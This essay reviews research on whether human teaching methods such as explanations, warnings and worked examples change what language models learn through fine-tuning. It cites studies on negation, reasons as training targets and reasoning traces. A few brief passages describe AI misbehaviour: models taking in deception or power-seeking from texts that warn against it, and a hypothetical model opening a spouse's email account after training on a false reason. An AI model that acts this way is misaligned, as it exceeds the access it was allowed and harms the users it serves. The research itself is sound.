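# Which Human Teaching Practices Work When Models Are Trained by Gradient Descent

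## What a gradient update does, and how to tell whether a teaching practice carries over

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. They learn by gradient descent. A computer measures the error in the network's prediction, works out how each of its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) contributed to that error, and shifts them all slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Human teaching looks very different. A teacher explains why an answer is wrong, works a problem on the board, criticises a draft, states a rule and its purpose, or puts easy exercises before hard ones.

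Developers of language models have borrowed all of these practices, partly to improve reasoning and coding and partly to shape what models refuse, whether they tell the truth, and how they act when nobody is checking. It is hard to tell whether the practices work on models, because a model trained on explanations will usually produce good explanations afterwards, and that alone does not show that the explanations changed anything else it does.

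### Training by prediction and by reward

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model goes through trillions of tokens, mostly from the internet, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

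where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. A gradient update replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla L$ has one entry per weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe that entry as how much better or worse the whole model's predictions would have been if the one weight had been a little different.

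Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on a narrower set of data. The developer supplies prompts with the responses the model should give, and usually only the response tokens count towards the loss. A small amount of SFT can change a model's behaviour a lot. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel he was surprised to learn from the InstructGPT paper that a model that only continued text became conversational after brief fine-tuning on text that looked like conversations, and that it kept its knowledge from pretraining.

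In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own responses and a reward function scores them. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with reward $R$, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[(R(x,y)-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. Responses that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less so. The sum is the one from SFT with its sign reversed, and a single number now multiplies it. Karpathy's example is a mathematics problem with a hundred attempts, three of them correct. RL raises the probability of every token in those three, wrong turns included, which Karpathy calls "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who found the solution would go back over it and sort the good steps from the bad.

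### A training text with a warning in it

A training text might read, "The following story is false. Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold." If the model gives "gold" a probability of 0.02 after "won the 100m", the loss at that position is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The update raises the model's raw score for "gold" in proportion to 1 − 0.02 and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. If repeated training raises the probability of "gold" to 0.5, the loss there falls to about 0.7. The model is trained to predict the warning in the same way, so the warning's words become more likely as an opening. They are also part of the context from which the model predicts "gold". The procedure has no further step in which a warning, or any other advice in the text, changes how the rest of the text counts toward the loss.

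Two different changes to the weights would lower this loss. The model could store that Sheeran won the race, or it could store that a document with such a warning goes on to describe Sheeran's win. Both changes fit the training text equally well and lead to different answers only when a user asks who won.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tried this with whole documents that told fabricated stories and repeatedly warned that the stories were false. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on these documents raised its average belief rate, a measure of how often its answers treated the claims as true, from 2.5% to 88.6%. Models given the same documents in the prompt identified the claims as false. According to a news report on the paper, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, specific corrections, such as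 naming Noah Lyles as the real winner, still left the rate at 39.9% across six claims. The effect also occurred with documents that warned a model against deception and power-seeking, which matters more for anyone hoping to teach good conduct by describing bad conduct.

People do not generally make this mistake. One reader commented on the *Negation Neglect* post that nobody finishes it thinking that Sheeran has an Olympic medal. Framing may still affect what a model learns in training, however. In an informal follow-up with framings of roughly equal length, the LessWrong user gabeorosan found that a flat denial did little to lower models' belief, while attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert dispute it, lowered belief significantly. gabeorosan guesses that these framings more closely resemble pretraining text. If so, the wording of a lesson can determine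 which of the two changes training makes to the weights.

### Learning from the prompt and learning into the weights

In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning is a change that gradient updates store in the weights. Experimenters can separate the two by freezing the weights, so that anything learned must come from the prompt, and then unfreezing them. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) used this method to compare different orders of practice.

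Karpathy likens knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and text in the prompt to working memory. Patel roughly estimates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 keeps about 0.07 bits in its weights per pretraining token, while each prompt token adds about 320 kilobytes to the model's temporary store, about 35 million times as much.

Information in a model's weights can conflict with information in its prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gave a model the sentence "Trrrrqe lives in Kjheergg" and asked where Trrrrqe lives. The base model answered Kjheergg. The fine-tuned version answered Qtbnaaa, using its weights instead of the prompt, though for some other names it still followed the prompt.

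*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, tended to generalise by similarity to stored examples when the information was in context, and by a rule when it was in the weights. This seems to favour teaching principles through training, but more recent experiments with a large pretrained model suggest the opposite.

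### The argument for carry-over

The case for teaching models the way we teach people has three premises. The first is that a teaching practice helps people because it shows them which rule is meant when several fit the examples. Suppose a help desk trainee watches a colleague refuse, ten times, to open the email account of a customer's spouse. The refusals fit both "never touch email accounts" and "give no access without the owner's consent". One sentence of explanation would make clear which rule was meant. An explanation here means text that says why an action is right or wrong by linking the case to a general principle.

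Supporters and critics of the analogy between human learning and gradient descent agree that people can learn a skill from an explanation. Buckman, who rejects the analogy in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, takes this for granted. The premise also includes a reason why explanations help. If they help people mainly by holding their attention, a model that processes every token anyway has little to gain from them.

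The second premise is that a model trained on human text can represent the same information. The third is that the update makes the model act on that information when the teacher is absent. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested both by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities in 3,600 training examples. For the celebrities used in the test, the training examples always put the name before the description ("Daphne Barrington", then the film she directed), and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the dataset in the prompt, the model scored nearly perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, worse than its chance-level score before fine-tuning, because it always chose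 names that had been prediction targets in training.

The second premise holds reasonably well, at least for simple inferences, and the third fails in its simplest form. Results on other datasets weaken both conclusions. On syllogisms in nonsense words, fine-tuning beat chance, though in-context learning did much better. On a set of related facts about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the set supported them. When training gave only a category's parent and the test asked what followed from that, in-context learning hardly helped either.

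Lampinen and colleagues then found a fix. They prompted a model with the training data, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose to about the in-context level, and on several other tests it exceeded that level. This gives the third premise limited support. The model drew the inferences in context, and the updates stored the conclusions once they were in the training data. The experiment does not show that updates can produce such inferences on their own. It also tested only facts, and a disposition to refuse or to be honest may spread through a model differently.

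### Evolution, breeding and learning within a lifetime

Buckman would expect the third premise to fail. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to human evolution, and only in-context learning corresponds to human learning. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Fine-tuning a model in a new skill takes a large dataset and can wreck an old skill, whereas human skills fade slowly. These mismatches disappear when training is compared with evolution, which is also slow, draws on the experience of many ancestors and can lose what it once built. Buckman adds that the two are linked mathematically, since under a few assumptions natural selection changes a trait, on average, along the gradient of fitness. If the analogy is right, explanations belong in the prompt, because evolution has no way to take in reasons.

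Selective breeding resembles training more closely, because a breeder chooses the environment and the trait to favour. But a breeder cannot tell a dog why biting is wrong and can only breed from dogs that do not bite. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, cites both successes and failures of breeding. Breeding produced loyal dogs, but selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced hens that bullied their neighbours into laying fewer. The selection criteria were ambiguous, and the insects and hens met them in ways nobody intended. An explanation removes this kind of ambiguity for a person. The optimist replies that developers can supply far denser supervision than any breeder, down to billions of individual input–output pairs.

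Critics of the evolution analogy say it compares the wrong levels. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, points out that evolution acts on genes, which specify a learning process and a reward system that then shape a mind. Gradient descent changes the model's cognition directly, as learning does within a human lifetime. Buckman concedes that language models have more parameters than the human genome can hold, which Pope sees as a further reason to compare them with brains. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope adds that a human brain makes perhaps 1.2 billion updates in twenty years and that death then erases the result, apart from what culture passes on, which is not how any developer trains models.

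Steve Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to program code, lifetime learning to training, and the thinking adult to the trained model. In this comparison, gradient updates correspond to the lifetime learning in which human teaching takes place. Byrnes also notes a difference that supports Buckman's argument. People keep learning while they work through a problem, whereas GPT-3, the 2020 language model, did not update its weights as it answered. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that few historical comparisons of any kind would meet the strict standard Pope uses to dismiss evolution.

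In a conversation with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed pretraining and RL between evolution and on-the-spot human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

Pope and Byrnes make the stronger argument about mechanism, since an update directly changes the weights that produce behaviour. But that isn't enough to support the third premise, because the updates in *Negation Neglect* also changed the weights directly, and the model learned the opposite of the lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a related worry, that a model can learn to predict what people say about betraying a friend without becoming any less likely to betray one. Buckman's mismatches mostly concern how much data training needs and how well its results last. They leave open whether repeating a reason across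 enough training texts narrows down the rule a model learns, which can be determined only by experiment.

### What a fair test compares

A teaching practice carries over to gradient descent if adding it to training changes a model's later behavior in new situations more than adding the same amount of other text would. A fair test therefore needs the following comparisons.

- The same behaviour without the practice. A second copy of the model trains on identical prompts and identical final responses, with the reasons, steps or criticism taken out. Without this copy, the good conduct in the examples may be doing all the work.
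- An equal token count. An example with an explanation is longer, so it gives the model more text to train on. The control needs extra examples or other text to make up the difference.
- Irrelevant or shuffled content. Each example gets an explanation that belongs to a different one. Vocabulary, tone and length stay the same while the link between case and principle disappears. If shuffled reasons work as well as the right ones, the reasoning was not what helped.
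- Held-out situations. The test cases should be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning different in kind from the training examples. Rephrased training items show only that the model has learned the material.
- No help at test time. The explanation, rule or critic must be gone from the prompt, or the test measures in-context learning.

The celebrity experiment meets several of these conditions. Both versions of the model had the same facts, the questions reversed the training sentences, and the fine-tuned model answered with no documents in the prompt. The versions were less closely matched on the largest datasets, where the prompt held only an eighth of the documents because the documents partly repeated one another and very long prompts interfered with the model's answers. However, the main comparisons have no version trained on shuffled inferences, so they cannot separate the effect of the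 added conclusions from that of training on more text about the same names.

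## Explanations as inputs, as prediction targets and as priors

The celebrity experiment tested whether a model could use facts it had trained on. A teacher's explanation instead identifies which features of a case matter, and researchers have disagreed about where in training to use it.

### What counts as an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, use "explanation" to mean whatever a person would write when asked why an input has its label. Each item in e-SNLI, one of the datasets they use, has two sentences and a label for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one item, the first sentence says that a baby decides a guitar looks fun to play with, and the second is "A blonde baby." The label is "neutral", and the human-written explanation is "Not all babies are blonde."

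The same item could also come with a description, an instruction or a worked example. A description, such as "The first sentence mentions a guitar", is true but doesn't help in choosing the label. An instruction, such as "Answer 'neutral' when the first sentence leaves the second open", covers every case but doesn't show why this one falls under it. A worked example would give a similar pair with the steps to its answer. Only the explanation connects a detail of this case, the hair colour, to a general fact that settles the label.

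*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) includes the learner's own behaviour in its definition of an explanation, which links a situation, what the agent did in it, and the abstract structure of the task. If an agent turns on an oven, "turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" is an explanation, but "the oven is silver" is not, unless colour matters to the task. The paper also counts descriptions that pick out task-relevant properties, and one of the two types of explanation in its experiments is of this kind. It concedes that the boundary is vague.

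### Three places in the training objective

Hase and Bansal start from the usual account of supervised learning, which looks for the most probable weights $\theta$ given inputs $X$ and labels $Y$:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\, p(\theta\mid X,Y),\qquad p(\theta\mid X,Y)\propto p(Y\mid X,\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns this into the familiar loss on the labels plus a penalty, $-\log p(\theta)$, on weights that seemed implausible beforehand. An explanation $e$ can join $Y$ as a target the model learns to produce. It can join $X$ as an input. It can also act as a prior, by changing $p(\theta)$. For one training example with input $x$ and label $y$, the losses look like this:

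| Role of the explanation | Loss | What the model needs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,e)$ | The input and an explanation |
| Target | $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p_\theta(e\mid x)$ | The input |
| Prior | $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p(\theta\mid e)$ | The input |

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. The prior also requires a function $\mathcal{I}$ that turns a set of explanations into a preference over weights, $p(\theta\mid\{e\})=\mathcal{I}(\{e\})$. If an annotator marks "guitar" as irrelevant, a developer can penalise the model for being sensitive to that word. Translating "Not all babies are blonde" into a penalty is much harder.

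An input needs a source, since nobody wants to write an explanation for every new question. Hase and Bansal's solution is to retrieve explanations of earlier examples. The retrieved text is a hidden variable $Z$, and the model averages over its possible values:

$$p(\theta\mid X,Y)\propto\int p(Y\mid Z,X,\theta)\,p(Z\mid X)\,p(\theta)\,dZ$$

The roles perform very differently in practice, although in principle they can have the same effect. In a simple regression, for example, a teacher can move the student's fitted line to any slope, either by adding one labelled point or by changing the student's prior.

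Hase and Bansal tested retrieved explanations on an invented task. Each input was a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depended on whether one integer appeared more often than another. The first two numbers determined which pair to count. A sequence starting with 962 and 1 meant comparing 80s with 40s, and one starting with 962 and 2 meant comparing 17s with 27s. The explanation was the lookup entry (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). With 5,000 training sequences and 500 such entries, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, stayed below 65% accuracy without explanations and exceeded 95% with explanations retrieved from other sequences. With ten times as many training sequences but no explanations, it reached only 87%.

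The advantage disappeared on three real datasets. With all 549,367 training examples of e-SNLI, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.4%. The differences were just as small on SemEval and TACRED, where the task is to identify how two things named in a sentence are related. None of the differences was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal suspect that these datasets fail at least one precondition for success. An explanation has to supply something the model could not easily infer from the input, and it has to be relevant to other examples. "Not all babies are blonde" meets both conditions poorly, because it probably adds little to what a pretrained model has already learned and few other examples involve blonde babies.

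Hase and Bansal reviewed four earlier projects that had trained models to write natural-language explanations as well as labels, but ran no experiments of their own with explanations as targets. None of the four projects had found an improvement on the task. Hase and Bansal called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting its answers.

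### A 60-token reason and a one-token label

Simple arithmetic may account for part of the disappointment. Suppose the target consists of a 60-token reason and a one-token label, and training averages the loss over all of them:

$$L=\frac{1}{61}\Big(\ell_{\text{label}}+\sum_{i=1}^{60}\ell_i\Big)$$

The label now has 1/61 of the weight, compared with all of it in label-only training. Its share of the loss varies, because predictable tokens add little to it. If the model gives each token of the reason a probability of 0.9 and the label 0.5, the reason contributes 60 × 0.105, or 6.3, and the label 0.69, about a tenth of the total. Most of the update still goes into wording. A developer can correct this by averaging the two losses separately and setting their relative weight with $\lambda$. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) instead leaves the answer out of the loss, so the model trains only on justifying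 an answer already in its context.

The order matters as well. The probability of a reason $r$ and a label $y$ splits in one of two ways:

$$p(r,y\mid x)=p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(r,y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(r\mid x,y)$$

When the reason comes before the label, the model learns to predict the label from the input and a reason that somebody else wrote. Once deployed, it has to write the reason itself, and any mistake in the reason carries over into the label. The extra text can still help when an answer takes several steps to compute, as with long reasoning traces in mathematics.

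When a model is trained to give the label before the reason, it predicts the label from the input alone. Training on the reason can help the model predict the label only by changing weights that both predictions share, and generation can stop after the label. This order is a cleaner test of whether explanations change what a model learns than putting the reason first, which gives the model extra computation before it answers.

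### Agents that learned to predict explanations

The strongest evidence for explanations as prediction targets comes from outside language modelling. Lampinen and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents with no prior knowledge of language in simulated 2D and 3D rooms. Each room held four objects that varied in colour, texture, position and either shape or size. One object was unique in one of these attributes, and the agent earned a reward for picking it. The values of the other attributes came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four objects to find the odd one out.

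During training, a program gave the agent two types of explanation. A property explanation, given before the agent chose, named the relevant features of the object it was facing. A reward explanation, given afterwards, named the features that made the choice right or wrong, much like a critique. A separate output of the network learned to predict these texts. In the main experiments, the prediction loss was added to the reinforcement-learning loss with a weight of 0.033, so that the two would be roughly similar in size early in training. The agent got no instructions for using the explanations, and it received none during testing.

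In a harder variant, the relevant dimension changed from episode to episode and the agent had to discover it by experiment. In the first three trials, it could change one object's colour, shape or texture and see whether picking the resulting odd one out earned a reward. In the fourth, it could not change the objects, and the reward was ten times as large.

| Task | Success with explanations | Success without |
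|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Learning to experiment, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Learning to experiment, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

The 2D agents trained without explanations mainly learned the easy features. They solved the task when position mattered, partly solved it when colour did, and hardly learned shape or texture.

Another experiment was closer to the case of the help desk trainee whose ten refusals fit two different rules. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could use any of the three to choose it. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents without explanations chose by colour 55% of the time, by shape 24% and by texture 15%. Agents whose explanations mentioned only colour chose by colour 95.5% of the time. Those with shape-only explanations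 chose by shape 87.5% of the time, and those with texture-only explanations chose by texture 86.2% of the time. The reward never favoured one feature over another, so the agents' preference came from the text they had learned to predict.

The controls rule out several simpler accounts.

- Explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms, with the same templates and vocabulary, gave no benefit on any task. Practice at predicting sentences was therefore not enough.
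- Explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had done led to much slower learning on the basic 2D task and to none on the experimentation task.
- Agents that received explanations as inputs did no better than agents without any. Giving explanations as inputs and targets together was worse than using them only as targets, presumably because the agent could copy the text from one to the other.
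- In a property-teaching curriculum, half the episodes named a property such as "red" and rewarded the agent for picking the matching object. This barely sped up learning of the odd-one-out task.
- Reconstructing the image at every step, which supplies far more training signal than a sentence, was neither necessary nor sufficient.

These experiments were small, with two to five training runs per condition, and the explanations were short templates that named the relevant feature. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predicting the same information in a form other than language would probably work too. Their results support training on what matters in a case, but provide less evidence about whether the reasons have to be in prose.

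### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers' results seem to conflict on explanations both as inputs and as targets. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the learners' prior training and feedback. The language models in the earlier projects were pretrained and got a correct label for every example. The agents had no pretraining and received only a reward, which did not show which feature it depended on. When Lampinen and colleagues simplified the 2D task so that only position and colour ever mattered, agents without explanations learned just as fast as those with them. A dataset like e-SNLI, on which a model reaches 91% from labels alone, may resemble that easier version.

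In Hase and Bansal's invented task, the model was missing a lookup entry. Explanations helped so much as inputs because retrieval supplied that entry at test time.

The tests also measured different things. If explanations led a model to rely on one reliable feature instead of another, its accuracy on more examples from the same source would not change. Only a test that separates the features would reveal the difference. Hase and Bansal ran such a test with explanations as inputs. During training, the pair of integers that determined the label always agreed with an irrelevant pair. The explanations did not lead the model to use the right pair, and accuracy stayed around 75%, the score of a model that answers 1 whenever the comparison within either pair indicates 1.

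A network can ignore an explanation given as input without increasing its loss if the rest of the example already determines the label. Ignoring an explanation it has to predict does increase the loss, because an agent that represents only colour will fail to predict sentences about shape. Lampinen and colleagues give much the same account of why inputs failed in their experiments. This difference is a good reason to use explanations as targets when the training examples leave the intended lesson ambiguous, as is usual in teaching a model how to behave.

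### Reasons as auxiliary targets for language models

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, brought a similar arrangement to language models. PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, wrote a reason for each training item. Much smaller T5 models then trained on two tasks, with a prefix indicating whether to give the label or the reason, under the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

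The label has its own loss, so its contribution does not shrink to 1/61 of an average. For comparison, another version wrote the reason and then the label as a single sequence. The table gives accuracy for a T5 model with 220 million parameters on e-SNLI, a harder inference dataset (ANLI), commonsense questions (CQA) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP).

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
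|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Reason, then label, in one sequence | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Label and reason as separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Combining the same reasons and labels into a single target removed most of the gain, and on two datasets the result was slightly worse than label-only training. This partly explains the earlier failures with explanations as targets. Training on separate tasks helped most on ANLI, where the label-only model was weakest. With an eighth of e-SNLI's examples, it beat label-only training on the full dataset. The comparison includes no model trained on mismatched reasons, so we can't tell how much the content of the reasons contributed.

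In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small models on three sets of commonsense questions. Putting the reason after the label gave higher accuracy than putting it before in all nine combinations of model and dataset. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CQA with labels only, 67.2% with the reason first and 70.9% with the label first. When they shuffled the words within each reason, accuracy fell slightly to 69.6% with the label first, but to 34.6% with the reason first. A few key words after the label worked about as well as the full reason.

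The models therefore did not need a grammatical or coherent argument to benefit. But each shuffled reason still belonged to its own question. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the jumbled reason still contains "strength", the idea that connects the question to the answer. The experiment leaves open whether the models would benefit without this link between a case and its principle.

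More recent work confirms the effect of order on larger models. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict dementia within five years from health records. They measured the probability that a model ranks a future patient above someone who stays healthy, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Across 504 configurations, training on labels alone averaged 0.734, and training with reasons before the label averaged about 0.6. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, labels alone scored 0.782, reasons before the label 0.738, and the same reasons after the label 0.814. The larger model showed the same pattern.

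Poor reasons do not seem to be the cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of them as accurate and faithful to the records. Adding five worked cases with similar reasons to the prompt also raised an untrained model's score from 0.552 to 0.648. However, Su and colleagues did not test the same cases without the reasons, so the cases alone may account for the gain.

Reason-first training works better on mathematics than on other tasks. When Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared it with label-only training on 18 datasets in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, accuracy fell on 11 but rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics sets. Replacing the reasons with blank tokens of equal length undid the harm, which they take as proof that the content of the reasons caused it. But blank tokens are trivial to predict, so this control also removes most of the competition with the label for the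 gradient update. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), faithful traces of parsing and pathfinding algorithms were worse targets than bare answers, even when the training budgets matched.

*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025), the most direct successor to *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, uses calls to a health advice line in Alberta. T5 models first learned to write reasons, then to predict the nurse's recommendation and explain it. As training went on, they had to explain their own predictions more often and the correct answers less often. This method outperformed both label-only training and a rerun of Hsieh and colleagues' method, whether the reasons came from nurses or a language model. The extra training stage makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reasons.

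### False, irrelevant and leaking reasons

Suppose a developer trains a model on the help desk refusals and attaches a false reason, that the software cannot open other people's accounts. This still has the form of an explanation because it ties the case to a general principle. The gradient update cannot test whether the reason is true, just as it could not test the story about Ed Sheeran. A model that acted on this reason would open the spouse's account once it had a tool that could do so.

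None of these experiments used deliberately false reasons for training, but the confounded test suggests that such reasons would strongly influence what a model learns. In that test, "It is the odd one out by shape" predicted the reward no better than the same sentence about colour, yet it determined most of the agents' choices. Correct labels are only a weak safeguard against false reasons. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a step-by-step audit of medical models, places the risk where a short answer does little to constrain a long reason, so that a student model can imitate the form of an expert's explanation while getting its claims wrong. In a sample of 100 errors that reason-first models made and label-only models avoided, Zhu and colleagues found illogical reasons in 57 and off-topic ones in 18.

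Random explanations gave the odd-one-out agents no benefit, but *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) found that even nonsense can help a language model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations, and training on labels with explanations beat training on labels alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating. They then replaced each explanation with random words drawn from the whole collection of explanations. On ratings of naturalness, the random words produced between a fifth and three-fifths of the improvement from real explanations, depending on the test set. Random words from a dictionary helped much less.

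Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text keeps the model from overfitting, since models trained on labels alone began to overfit after one pass through the data. The agents in the odd-one-out task, by contrast, had failed to learn the task in the first place. For language models, comparing against label-only training therefore overstates what the reasons contribute, so the mismatched control is essential.

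A reason can also leak the answer, as in "This is a case for refusal because the account's owner has not agreed." If such a reason is an input at test time, whoever wrote it has already decided the answer, and Hase and Bansal warn that the benefit of human labelling can then be mistaken for an improvement in the model. If the model is trained to write the reason before the label, it can copy the label from the reason. Once it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss on the label is 0.01, and training on that token teaches the model almost nothing except copying. The model now makes the decision when it predicts the word "refusal", which is one of 60 in the reason.

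Su and colleagues' reasons could leak the diagnosis, because the model that wrote them had already seen it. A leak is harmless when the reasons come after the label, since the answer has already been given. This may be why the same text lowered the score when placed before the label but not after it.

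## Worked examples and the steps of a solution

Training on reasons before the answer worked best in mathematics, where the text before an answer is usually the working that produces it. A worked example is a problem printed with its working, and novices learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems unaided. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies, from elementary school to university, and found an average gain of 0.48 standard deviations.

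The advantage of worked examples fades as learners gain expertise and can become a disadvantage. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews this pattern. Tetzlaff and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies, summarised in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, compared teaching with more and less support. More support raised the results of learners with little prior knowledge by 0.505 standard deviations and lowered those of knowledgeable learners by 0.428.

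### Copying the steps or rewarding the answer

The machine counterpart of studying worked examples is SFT on solution traces. A trace for a problem $x$ has steps $r$ and then a final answer $a$. The loss covers both, as it does when a reason comes before a label.

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the trace is "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". Training on this trace raises the probability of those steps. If the model would have split 17 into 10 and 7 instead, training makes that route less likely, even though it also leads to 408. RL with a reward for the final answer is more like a student working alone and checking the answers at the back of the book. It rewards both routes equally, but it can only reinforce routes that the model already finds by itself.

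A student who has studied a worked example does not have to recite it, but a model trained on traces has to write its own trace for every new problem. If it makes an early mistake, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the limits of SFT.

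### Structure and content

Models can nevertheless learn a great deal from traces. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for high-school students, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well.

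These traces look little like textbook solutions. They are long and full of false starts, checks and changes of method, and a tidy solution follows at the end. To find out which features mattered, the researchers took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in different ways, and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. The student averaged 54.2% on four mathematics tests before training and 66.3% after training on the intact traces. An equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers still brought it to 63.1%. The other changes had these effects:

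| Change to the traces | Average score, by share changed |
|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 20%: 64.5; 50%: 64.2; 70%: 62.0; 100%: 2.7 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 20%: 62.3; 50%: 65.9; 100%: 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 57.2; 100%: 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 53.5; 100%: 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 33%: 63.7; 67%: 52.0; 100%: 44.5 |

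The changes to the steps did not alter the tidy solution, so deleting every step left an ordinary, correct worked example. The model trained on these examples scored almost five points lower than the untrained model.

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. Their results support the claim about structure better than the claim about content. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and small differences in the table mean little. Removing a fifth of the keyword sentences lowered the score more than removing all of them, which must be chance. Heavy damage to the structure lowered the score by much more than chance would explain. But the lowest score in the table came from a change to content, making every digit random.

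The loss plausibly explains the sudden fall between 70% and 100%. If 70% of digits are drawn at random from ten, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7% of the time, so a model that can work out the correct digit lowers its loss by favouring it. Once all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the model learns to write random digits. Scattered errors therefore largely cancel out over thousands of examples. The experiment did not include a consistent error, such as the same wrong rule for negative numbers in every trace, which would not cancel out.

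If a student learned almost as well from wrong solutions as from right ones, we would not say the student had followed the solutions. People do depend on correctness to some extent. Barbieri and colleagues found larger gains from correct examples alone than from incorrect examples or a mixture. The model could already do arithmetic and algebra, and it learned from the traces how to organise that work, with checks in the right places and a return to an earlier step when a check failed. It copied the organisation of the traces even when that organisation made no sense. After training on shuffled steps, it opened more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

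Another comparison by Li, Cao and colleagues fits the view that SFT only makes existing abilities more reliable. One attempt by a trained model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before training. Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely found a right answer in eight attempts at olympiad problems, hardly improved. Not everyone accepts this view. Yu and colleagues cite work in which ten traces with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning substantially, but also studies in which SFT let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

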